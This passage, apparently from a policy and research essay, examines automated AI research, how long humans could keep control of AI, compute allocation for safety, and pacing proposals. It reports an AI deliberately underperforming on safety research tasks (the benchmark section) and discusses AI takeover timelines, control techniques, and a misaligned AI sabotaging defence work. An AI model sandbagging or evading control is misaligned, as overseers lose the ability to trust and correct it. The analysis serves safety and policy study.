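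Capability research also has slow parts. OpenAI wrote in September that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and that overall progress would probably lag behind the growth in code and experiments. In the calculation, safety is at a disadvantage only if slow work makes up a larger share of safety research than of capability research. That seems likely because alignment research depends heavily on judging indirect evidence, but no one has measured either share.

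### What anyone has measured

Good measurements of how much AI speeds up research are rare, and the best ones are about engineering. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot at the end of November in which people had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. They were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 matched the others' eight-hour results in about 4.4 hours, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast.

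The experiment had no group without AI, so the full speed-up could be much larger than 1.8. But a script's running time is an ideal target for AI because it is easy to measure. The result supports the idea that work with a clear score is speeding up quickly, but it is not evidence about work without one.

Two other tests suggest that the newest models still leave plenty of work for people. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI staff do. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its capabilities index.

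None of this evidence measures how much automated research speeds up safety work. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled is about capabilities. The automated-researcher experiments come closest, but they don't give a speed-up either. Wen and Qiu's human baseline stopped at 0.23, so nobody knows how long people would have needed to reach 0.97. In the later study, the agents took 6.4 hours to beat a first attempt, which doesn't show how much time they would save on a finished piece of research.

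### Benchmarks for safety research

Capability researchers already have several benchmarks for how well AI can improve AI, while safety researchers have only narrow ones. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026), a short LessWrong post, lists AuditBench, which covers methods for auditing a model's alignment, and SAEScientist-Bench, which covers a tool used in interpretability. Labs also build or buy safety-research tasks for internal use, and at least two small companies specialise in making them. frmsaul calls for one large, general benchmark on which labs would compete to produce the AI that is best at safety research.

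Such a benchmark could show which tasks people can hand over, and to which models. It could also reveal when a model is worse at safety research than its other abilities would suggest. According to frmsaul, OpenAI has caught GPT-6 Astra deliberately underperforming on safety research tasks. A lab that saw only the poor results might have concluded that the problems were hard.

Some safety advances also make models more useful, so a benchmark might speed up capability research too. Frmsaul plausibly thinks this effect would be small next to the money and talent already going into capabilities. A bigger risk is that the benchmark would cover only tasks with a numerical score. It would then help AI get faster at the part of safety research that is already speeding up, where further gains could save at most 4 weeks in the 80% example.

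Bowkis and colleagues propose tests aimed at the other part. One is to give agents the notes and code from a research project that people finished too recently for the agents to have seen the outcome in training, and compare how the agents continue it with what the researchers did. Another is to have one AI hide errors in a large collection of papers while people, with AI help, try to find them. A third is to give non-experts questions that only an expert could answer unaided, and see whether AI assistance leads them to the right answer or just makes them more confident. All of these tests take time to prepare, since somebody has to know the right answers beforehand. They would also measure the slow part of the work while people can still recognise mistakes.

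## How long would the window last, and what fits into it?

The window closes when people can no longer control the AI that is helping them. Forecasts of how soon that could happen range from about a year to more than a decade, partly because forecasters are measuring different things.

### The forecasts

Cotra told 80,000 Hours that it might by default take about 12 months to get from automated AI research to vastly superhuman AI that could easily take over the world. The AI Futures Project's figure of 18 months is for the period from the Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI. That period starts earlier than Cotra's, because a lab can automate its coding before the rest of its research, and ends earlier, because AI that beats every human expert is still well short of vastly superhuman AI.

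The project has since brought its dates forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless labs deliberately slow down. By this they mean roughly the point at which a lab would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI arrives before 2028, which was less than 14 months away when they published on 10 November. Unless the Automated Coder already existed, they were giving about even odds that the 18-month stretch would take less than 14 months.

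Their main reason was METR's report on Anthropic. In August, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of that much acceleration by November below 4%. A forecast that changes this much because of one report could also change back. METR's central estimate was that Anthropic's scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. But Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4.

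Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, said in an interview (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*) that he sees a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. He also said that no current approach to alignment has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. The hope is that AI will find a better approach during the period of rapid progress, so the length of that period matters a lot.

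John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, expects AI to beat top experts at all computer work in three to four years, as 张 reported in *我们距离RSI还有多远* ("How far are we from RSI?").

Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind expects a slower path. In a debate with Kokotajlo, which Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave a 10–20% chance of a "software-only singularity" in the next three years. In that scenario, AI keeps improving itself with a fixed stock of chips and roughly the same real-world data, until perhaps ten years of progress take six months. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is now 2040. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2025, Erdil had predicted it was three decades away.

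Erdil did not estimate the length of the window. If AI gets good at some research in the late 2020s but can't do everything until 2040, people could have years of useful help from systems they can still control. But a 10–20% chance of a faster transition is far too high to plan only for the slow case.

### Why the forecasts differ

Much of the disagreement is about returns to research effort. Better AI does research faster, but each further improvement also takes more research than the last. For illustration, suppose AI doubles its research ability in four months and the next doubling requires 1.6 times as much research. The work now goes twice as fast, so the second doubling takes 0.8 times as long, or 3.2 months. If the pattern continues, ten doublings take about 18 months. If each doubling instead requires 2.4 times as much research as the one before, each takes 1.2 times as long, and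 ten doublings take more than eight and a half years.

These two cases differ only in how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Mowshowitz reads METR's report as finding no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic so far. That is evidence for the faster case, but it comes from about a year of research at roughly twice the old speed, so it can't show what would happen after several more doublings.

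Experiments also need chips. In Cotra's simple model, which weights labour and experiments equally, multiplying research labour by 100 without adding chips makes discovery 10 times as fast, so ten years of progress take one year. If labour has a weight of only 30%, discovery is about 4 times as fast, and the same progress takes two and a half years. Nobody knows the right weights for a lab that has far too few chips to test all its AI researchers' ideas.

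Erdil's doubt about data has a partial answer. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) expects automated researchers to make the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6, which took about six years, in one year. Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the improvement in pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) than better designs did. Most of the better data came from improved filtering and synthetic text, which machine-learning researchers can produce without expertise in any other field. Automated researchers could presumably do the same. But labs developed those methods while their stocks of chips were growing fast, so the finding does not show how far AI could get with a fixed stock.

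The last limit is that some steps must happen in sequence. Cotra compares a tenfold boost to researchers with putting them in a time warp, where they live ten days for every day outside. Their chips remain outside, so a month-long training run takes ten months from the researchers' perspective. If it takes eight more generations of models to reach vastly superhuman AI, and a lab needs at least six weeks to train and test each one, the process lasts at least 48 weeks no matter how many agents the lab runs. At three months each, it lasts two years.

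Schulman and two other researchers, Beren Millidge and Charlie O'Neill, expect these generations to get much shorter. According to 张, they think new models could eventually come out weekly, then daily, then hourly. They also gave reasons why progress might stall. O'Neill thought present methods might reach a limit before AI can invent their replacement. Millidge doubted that AI could keep setting its own goals and judging the results for long without going off course. Either problem would lengthen the window, and could leave people with capable AI they can still control.

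### When a window is usable

According to Cotra, safety researchers can use the window only if people can notice it approaching, it lasts at least six months to a year even if nobody slows down, and AI is good at more than AI research.

The evidence on detecting an acceleration is mixed. METR detected the one at Anthropic, but this took about two and a half full-time staff more than eleven weeks inside the company, and around fifteen interviews. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published that view on 5 November, 16 weeks later. The same delay would use up almost a third of a 12-month window and more than 60% of a six-month one.

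Anthropic's redactions also left outsiders little way to check METR's findings. Cotra would prefer the evidence to be public, because policymakers in Washington or Brussels can't justify decisions with serious downsides using rumours from San Francisco parties. A small government team might not be able to interpret the data quickly enough, or get people to listen. If nobody recognises the window in time, labs will probably keep dividing their compute as they did before.

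People also have to notice when the window is closing, which may be harder. Kokotajlo told the Senate that people at an automated lab would be like the board of a company made up entirely of AIs. The people would depend on AI-written explanations to know what was happening.

If the window lasts only days or weeks, Cotra's plan fails, because people probably wouldn't notice until it was too late. Only safety work finished beforehand would count. A six-month window is usable, but Wiblin thought a lab could easily spend three of those months debating how to respond, since the labs have written the plan down but may not have prepared to carry it out.

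Even a long window could be useless in Cotra's unlucky case, where AI is good only at AI research. Wiblin objected that such a narrow system wouldn't be very dangerous in itself. Cotra agreed that the danger would come at the end, when the narrow system finds a method that quickly produces a general superintelligence. People might then have only a few days of useful help.

Cotra also expects AI to be better at planning defences than at carrying them out, because plans get quicker feedback. A person can read a plan for responding to a pandemic and rate it in an hour, so developers can train AI to write good plans. It is much harder to train AI to manage the thousands of people and robots who carry out a plan over a year.

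The AI must also be willing to help. Cotra thinks misalignment would spoil an AI's work on other defences as much as its work on alignment research, though some people see it mainly as an obstacle to the latter. For example, an AI that wanted the option of threatening people with a biological weapon would have a reason to do biodefence work badly. Cotra is fairly optimistic that people can use control techniques to get useful work out of early systems they do not fully trust.

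### How much danger research could remove

The length of the window matters because safety research takes time to reduce the danger. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates how much time it might take. The catastrophe in this model is a permanent loss of human control over AI, and Gan divides the danger into two parts:

- State hazard is the danger from having a model of a given ability in the world. It builds up with every month people spend at that level.
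- Step hazard is the danger from moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how much capability the lab gains, not on how long this takes.

If a lab takes twice as long to cover the same ground, it doubles the state hazard and leaves the step hazard unchanged, unless it uses the time to learn something. In Gan's formula, safety knowledge reduces both:

danger per month = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−safety knowledge)

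A regulator wants to promise that the danger from three companies together will not exceed 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% a month each. It also wants to promise that no milestone will arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival could catch up in about a year. Full-speed development takes 18 months, so this deadline allows 30 months in total.

Without any safety research, the state hazard of the final model would be 2.82 a month, which means losing control after 11 days on average. That is about 57 times the ceiling, so the hazard has to halve about 5.8 times. At the usual 5% share of compute, one halving takes about eight months. Putting all compute into safety gives safety research 20 times as much, but with the diminishing returns that Gan assumes, learning is only 2.74 times as fast. One halving then takes 2.9 months, and all 5.8 take about 17 months.

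Seventeen months fits into 30, but a lab that puts all its compute into safety research makes no progress on capabilities. Gan's solution is for the lab to do safety research first and then follow its original development path a year late. This works because compute doubles every six months. Suppose a lab starts with 100 units and would have used 50 of them for capability research. A year later it has 400 units, so the same 50 units are only an eighth of its compute. At every later stage, the delayed lab has four times as much compute as it would have had on the original schedule, so it can reach each milestone exactly a year late and still have seven-eighths of its compute left for safety.

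This policy reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 2% if safety research is as productive as Gan's central case assumes. It keeps both promises as long as safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. Below 57%, no policy can keep both. Between 57% and 69%, Gan's results leave open whether any policy can.

Under this policy, customers get no service for 30 months, which loses 13% of the value of five years of service. In an alternative version, the lab does only safety research for 7.5 months and then gives 39% of its compute to customers. This loses 4.1% of that value and leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. Gan also assumes that compute keeps growing at the same rate whatever the lab does, which is doubtful for a lab that has stopped earning money from customers.

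The scenario depends on the extra year, because without it safety research alone would take 17 of the 18 months. If full-speed development takes 12 months, as the November forecasts suggest it might, even putting all compute into safety for the whole period would not be enough. The extra year would extend those 12 months to 24, and safety research would have to be at least 72% as productive as Gan assumes, if nothing else in the scenario changed.

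### Where Gan's numbers come from

The inputs are judgments rather than measurements, and Gan took most of them from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, including the 18 months, the 75% chance of catastrophe and the year's lead over a rival. That example also includes a guess that having outside assessors limit each company's risk would reduce the chance of catastrophe to 40%. Gan treated this as equivalent to a 12-month pause and calculated that a month of safety research at the usual share would have to remove 8.3% of all later danger to produce such a drop.

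The estimate of 2.9 months per halving is therefore based on a guess about an untried policy. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. If research is half as productive as assumed, the 17 months become 34, longer than the deadline allows.

Two other assumptions matter a great deal for the crunch period. In the main scenario, better models make capability research ten times as productive but do not speed up safety research at all. That is too pessimistic if automated alignment researchers work well on problems that don't yet have benchmarks. On the other hand, Gan assumes that everything learned from early models protects people equally well from later ones. If half of that knowledge goes out of date, learning first no longer keeps both promises, even at the assumed productivity.

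Experiments at Anthropic gave mixed evidence on whether knowledge carries over to stronger models, and the jump to AI that outperforms top experts would be much bigger than any they tested.

### Early or late in the window

In Gan's scenario, the lab covers half the distance in the last three months, which also contain three-quarters of the danger. A lab might delay switching to safety because stronger models could make better research assistants, but if it waits too long, it would do its safety research while running a model that is already dangerous.

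In the main scenario, a 12-month safety pause works best right at the start, when it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. Waiting is better only if stronger models make safety research much more productive and early findings also go out of date. If productivity triples and half the knowledge is lost, the best time to start is a little over nine months in, but waiting until then lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 30% to 27%. Starting too early does little harm, whereas starting after about month 16 or 17 does more harm than good.

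Cotra would spread the transition over ten years or more instead of one, but would rather move slowly throughout than stop for years and then jump. Gan's policy does stop development, then resumes it at full speed. This looks safe in Gan's model because the hazard of each step depends only on the distance covered. If fast progress makes each step more dangerous, for example because people have less time to study each AI model, Cotra's gradual approach would have the advantage.

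Slowing down is not enough by itself. Gan models a set of compute limits that would delay the final milestone by a year, one of the proposals in *How to pace the US frontier* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). If safety research achieves nothing in the extra year, Gan estimates that the limits would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the world would spend longer with each dangerous AI system.

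### What people could finish

Recent projects give some idea of what can be done in days or weeks. Anthropic's agents needed at most 48 hours to find a fix for a known failure that already had benchmarks. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and answered one main question about one company. OpenAI gave METR six days on its premises to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Kokotajlo considered this far too little, especially as METR could not examine the other incidents. AI labour can shorten the analysis in such investigations, but not the time it takes to get permission or arrange interviews.

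*Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) argues that people should now choose work that can produce results within 6 to 12 months. For technical researchers outside the labs, that means measuring AI progress, research automation and the labs' compute use, and investigating incidents and signs of misalignment. Jurkovic also wants some people to work on aligning and controlling the first automated researchers, and thinks most non-technical people in AI safety are pursuing plans that would take too long.

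That advice is right if the window lasts about a year, but it would be a mistake for everyone to follow it. Erdil's odds imply at least an 80% chance that the next three years pass without a software-only singularity, and even Kokotajlo's forecast leaves a substantial chance of this. In that case, the doctorates and new organisations that Ord recommends would have time to matter. The case for short projects is strongest for people who could start immediately and whose work would also be useful in a longer window.

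The entries below are rough judgments that assume experienced people start at once. The second column applies Gan's figure of 2.9 months per halving, with all of a lab's compute devoted to safety. Gan's ceiling requires 5.8 halvings.

| Time available | Most halvings of the danger | What people could finish | What they could not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 | Fixes for known failures that have good benchmarks; monitoring for the first automated researchers; two assessments like METR's, one after the other | Good tests of how well AI judges research that has no score; large stockpiles of protective equipment |
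| 12 months | 4 | Trials of the best fixes on several generations of models; a first round of tests of AI's research judgement; a state law or an agreement between labs, if drafting has already begun | The safety research that Gan's ceiling requires; a detailed treaty; new factories for vaccines or protective equipment |
| 24 months | 8 | The research that Gan's ceiling requires, if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes; stockpiles from existing factories; major growth at existing safety organisations | A doctorate started at the beginning; a mature new research field; perhaps theory that needs a long chain of insights |

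## Can rules or pledges keep compute on safety?

If a law or binding pledge could reserve a share of each lab's compute for safety research, much less would depend on people outside the labs. OpenAI's 20% pledge was hard to enforce partly because nobody had specified how to count the 20%, so newer proposals start by defining how to count a lab's compute.

### Audited accounts, caps and floors

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each lab publish audited accounts of how it uses its chips. The process has four steps:

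1. The lab logs every job, including who or what started it, the type of chip and the hours used. A research job also needs its code and data on record, with links to any AI agents it launched.
2. The lab converts the hours to a common unit, since chips differ in speed. Staff and AI classifiers then sort the jobs into capability research and everything else.
3. The lab publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks. It adds an estimated error rate and short descriptions of, say, 30 non-capability projects picked at random.
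4. An independent auditor checks the result.

Their invented example shows a lab's accounts before and after it moves compute away from capability research.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Monitors that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
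| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Most of the compute that leaves capability research goes to customers, and only 7 percentage points go to other research. A cap on capability research restricts only that use of a lab's chips, so a lab could obey it, sell all the compute it freed, and leave safety research at 4%.

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the period when AI-driven research becomes extremely fast, by a year. The research-speed formula in Gan's papers gives a similar delay. A lab that cut capability research from 64% of its compute to 15% would take about 27 months instead of 18 to get from the Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI. Dean and Larsen think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to negotiate something more durable.

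Minimum shares of compute, or floors, protect safety research more directly. Lifland and colleagues suggest that at least 70% of a lab's compute go to customers and at least 25% to safety research that the lab publishes. That leaves at most 5% for everything else, including all capability research. The government would adjust the floors as it learned how fast capabilities were still rising. Their alternative is to bar labs from using a model for AI research until perhaps nine months after its training ends.

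*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) makes a milder proposal: the 25% floor would start only when models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-6 Astra scores 169, and the AI Futures Project's model estimates that top-expert-dominating AI would score about 210. Labs might accept this promise because it doesn't require anything of them yet. But ptd equates five points with one doubling of METR's time horizon, which now takes about 3.6 months, so the floor might apply for less than four months before AI overtook the best experts.

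Labs have barely begun to keep accounts of this kind. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed compute allocation as a measure the public should be able to track. The company estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research and development compute from 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). This is a partial exception to labs' usual practice of not disclosing safety's share, but it covers only one week and so can't show a trend. The figure happens to match Dean and Larsen's starting example, where 4 points out of 68 are for non-capability research.

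### Customers or capability research?

Guaranteeing safety research a minimum share of compute means taking chips from something else. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether customers or capability research should lose those chips. As in Gan's other papers, the baseline is that capability research has 50% of the compute, safety 5% and customers 45%, and that 18 months at full speed carry a 75% chance of catastrophe.

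If the compute comes from customers, every new model arrives on schedule but customers get less service. If it comes from capability research, each percentage point delays the end of the 18 months by about three days, which gives safety researchers longer to learn before each more dangerous model arrives. In Gan's central case, taking a point of compute from capability research removes 25% more danger than taking a point from customers.

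Taking compute from capability research can also hurt customers more than taking it from them directly, because they wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will release when it finishes. How much they lose depends on how many of those chips could serve them. If customers could use more than about 63.5% of the lab's compute once capability research finishes, they lose less if the compute for reducing danger comes from them now. If they could use less than that, capability research should contribute compute too.

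Gan then limits what customers may lose to 11.5% of the services they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth. If all the extra safety compute is diverted from customers at a constant rate, safety's share of compute rises to 14.8% and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. The chance falls further, to 51%, if the lab starts with more than a third of its compute in safety and cuts that to 5% by the time it is halfway to the final capability level. If the chance at full speed is 25%, the same approach lowers it to 14%.

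Safety research does more good early, because its findings reduce all the danger still to come. Customers also lose less by it then, because the lab has fewer chips and weaker models. A pledge that leaves most of the compute until the end, as OpenAI's may have done, provides it too late, and so does a floor that starts at 205 points.

Letting the lab cut capability research as well improves the result by less than one percentage point at this budget. It helps more if society will accept larger losses of service. With a budget six times as large and customers able to use all the freed chips, it lowers the chance of catastrophe from 30% to 21%.

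The answer also changes if capability research already takes more than 64% of a lab's compute. Anthropic's filing for its share listing implies that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes from this that extra safety compute should come from capability research, not from customers whose access is already rationed. But the 73% includes free users and some safety work, so capability research's share could be below 64%.

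These percentages depend on the same guess about how productive safety research is as Gan's other results, and they assume a single lab with no rival that responds. The comparison between early and late spending is more useful than the exact chance of catastrophe. Even the best customer-funded plan leaves about even odds of disaster in the 75% case, so a floor of this size would need other measures alongside it.

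### Amodei's second essay

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean as a policy, and warns that lawmakers will reach for a flawed version if nobody works out a better one first. Amodei offered an outline on 30 November. It consists of five principles for a law covering companies at or near the frontier, which Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, summarises:

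1. Labs assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers examine the models, and the government can block a release, a training run or internal use.
3. Outside evaluators work inside the labs.
4. Labs wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones.
5. Labs may not train or deploy models above certain capability levels without matching gains in safety and security.

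None of these reserves a fixed share of compute for safety, though the waiting period comes closest. Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen. In the version Anthropic has adopted for itself, the new model may do safety and security work during the wait but not capability research, which continues with the previous model. Safety researchers therefore have the best AI labour to themselves during that time.

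Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and opposes weakening companies' liability for harm. Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees with both positions in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. An Anthropic draft bill that leaked earlier in the autumn would have left states less freedom. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that the draft would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than passing nothing.

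Anthropic has taken several steps without waiting for a law. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next, and has delayed pretraining its next model from November until January at the earliest. It has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, and paused general releases of new frontier models until it has better safeguards against misuse. Parekh adds that dozens of technical staff had already moved from capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others, including senior capability leads, were following.

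Moving those researchers is the opposite of diversion, and Anthropic did it just after METR found that its progress was speeding up. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay to pretraining, whereas both of OpenAI's pauses followed a failure. Investors did not seem to mind, since Anthropic's shares were up about 8% on the morning of the announcement. But the evidence comes from the company's own account, and Amodei calls the steps experiments, not permanent commitments. The 14 days are also less than a quarter of the shortest wait he recommends for everyone.

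In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had already objected to letting the industry police itself, noting that Amodei wanted to set the pace of a race that Anthropic was winning. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune when discussing the labs' earlier slowdowns that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", not ad hoc decisions.

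### How much time the steps would buy

The day after the essay appeared, Lifland replied for the AI Futures Project, which supports the first three principles and likes the waiting period. Its median estimates of the delay from each step, together with Dean and Larsen's figure for a cap, are:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Putting off one pretraining run by six weeks | 2 to 3 days |
| A 14-day wait for every new model | About 4 weeks |
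| A 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | 3.5 to 5 months |
| A 15% cap on capability research | About a year |

The figures for the two waits measure their effect on top-expert-dominating AI. The figure for the pretraining delay measures its effect on dangerous capabilities generally, and the figure for the cap measures its effect on the intelligence explosion. The figures for the waits assume that labs apply them to every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. All four figures come from people who prefer the cap, and Lifland thinks the figure for the first wait is slightly too low.

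Still, the order makes sense. Researchers who put off a training run can keep improving their methods and apply what they have learned when the run starts. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) calls this build-up a "software overhang" and warns that it could produce a sudden burst of progress or be stolen in the meantime. A cap on research compute limits the build-up by slowing those improvements.

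The 14-day wait could also make a lab lose first place if it were the only one waiting throughout takeoff, because Cotra expects one leading lab to be only about four weeks ahead of the next.

The AI Futures Project disagrees more sharply with the fifth principle. Under a common version of it, a lab must stop if it can't convince auditors that a model is safe. Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on judgment while under heavy pressure to let progress continue, and might approve dangerous models. They might also wait until danger is too close to slow down in time. A compute cap avoids these judgments, but it slows both safe and unsafe work.

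Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and seek an international deal, because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, and that careful choices can make the risks very small. They disagree mainly about how hard alignment is. If Amodei is right, waiting a few months at each step might be enough. Lifland's view implies that even the 15% cap is only a first step.

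### What counts as safety research

Safety and capability research overlap, and Dean and Larsen admit that they have no crisp way to separate them and that many cases are borderline. They therefore count any work that improves capabilities at all as capability research, even if it also improves safety. This makes cheating harder, but much ordinary alignment work would then compete with pure capability research for the 15% allotted to capabilities, and a lab in a race might well choose the pure capability research.

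A looser definition has the opposite problem. Gan tested what happens if a regulator has to fix the shares before knowing how safety research works. The fixed rule leaves the chance of catastrophe within 0.15 percentage points of the best choice if safety work has no effect on capabilities. If safety work speeds up capabilities, the chance can be 5.9 points higher than under the best choice, because the regulator would have demanded more safety had it known.

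Lifland and colleagues propose that auditors check whether a lab has released the code and results from its safety compute, with limited exceptions. The auditors would not have to decide what the work was for. A lab has little reason to present a valuable capability advance as safety work if its rivals will read it. But the exceptions could become large, because published tests for hidden misalignment may end up in the training data of the models they are meant to catch, and some security research would help attackers.

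A floor for compute also does not guarantee the quality of safety research. A lab could fill its 25% with easy, repetitive experiments while its best people worked on capabilities. Anthropic pointed out in September that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models does, so its share of compute understates the effort involved, as 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reported ("Claude already leads 26% of internal AI research and development"). This partly justifies a low share today, but it will be a weaker justification once AI agents do most of the safety research, because their labour uses compute.

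### Compute the auditors can't see

A lab can break almost any rule about research by doing the forbidden work on chips that nobody is watching. Lifland therefore argues that auditors must check both that the chips they can see are doing what the lab reports and that the lab has no others. A lab might rent chips through another company. It might also use a model it sells to the public to do research, record the work as serving customers, and bring the results back in-house. Rules on waiting periods and training approvals have the same weakness, so they also need audited compute accounts.

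Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would not work against a lab determined to cheat. With extra measures, they think auditors could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a lab under a 15% cap could be using 21%. With the square-root returns in Gan's model, its research would be about 18% faster than the cap was meant to allow. A 6% error is tolerable for a cap meant to halve the speed of research, but it is larger than the 4% that the lab in Dean and Larsen's example spends on safety and other non-capability research.

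Current records fall well short of this. Gan notes that Anthropic based its 6% estimate on best-effort labels for a single week and that, according to its filing, the company plans compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Six AI and chip companies promised independent audits of their safety controls in September's White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but the accord doesn't specify how much compute should go to safety.

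### Antitrust law

Competitors that agree to limit what they produce usually risk breaking antitrust law. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts questioned for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

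Whether or not the suit succeeds, it gives company lawyers a reason to discourage the talks that a joint cap would need. Disclosure is easier, because a lab can publish its own accounts without an agreement with its rivals. A cap imposed by law would largely remove the problem, because the labs would be following the law rather than an agreement among themselves.

### Would China overtake?

The usual objection to slowing American labs is that Chinese labs would carry on. Parrack replies that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. If China has one unit and puts half of it into research, the United States has nine. An American lab could match China's research with half a unit, leaving the country 8.5 units for other uses, 17 times China's remaining half.

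The American advantage in chips is smaller between individual labs, at about 3.5 to 1. If the American lab capped capability research at 15% of its compute while the Chinese lab spent 64% on it, the American lab would have about 18% less compute for that research than its rival. A cap of about 20% would leave the two roughly level, and the American lab would keep whatever lead it already had in models and methods.

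That argument depends on export controls continuing to limit China's chip supply and on China not pooling its compute in one project. Parrack treats doubts about both as serious objections. If China can steal American models, faster American progress gives it more to steal, so Lifland and colleagues think an American slowdown would slow China too. A year's restraint therefore looks like an acceptable risk if security and export controls hold. The many years of restraint that Lifland wants would need China's agreement.

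### Waiting for Congress

Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared legislators to Treebeard, the slow-talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals before Congress in early December, none of them law: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

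Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after enactment. Even if Congress passed the act in January 2027, which would be remarkably fast, they would begin in July 2028. In its November forecast, the AI Futures Project gave roughly even odds that top-expert-dominating AI would exist before the start of 2028. Lifland and colleagues believe the government could act faster if it wanted to, and could require pacing today with almost no preparation. But if the crunch period begins when the forecast suggests, most of the rules in force will be ones that labs or states have already adopted.

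Audited accounts could be ready in time. Dean and Larsen would first have labs include them in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 already requires, then move them into financial reports, where a false statement carries real liability. Staff, investors and rivals could then see within weeks that a lab was moving compute out of safety, but nothing would oblige the lab to move it back without a cap or a floor.

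## Could outside researchers get the models and the compute?

Unless a cap or a floor keeps labs' compute on safety, outside researchers will have to do some of the safety work that labs neglect. They would need good models, both to study and to use as research agents, and chips to run experiments on. The labs control the best models and are buying a growing share of the chips.

### Why a lab sells its best model

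A lab with close rivals has to sell its best model, because customers will otherwise buy a rival's, but a lab that is well ahead can choose not to. Cotra gave 80,000 Hours the example of the leading company in *AI 2027*, which sells products slightly better than its competitors' and keeps its best model for its own use.

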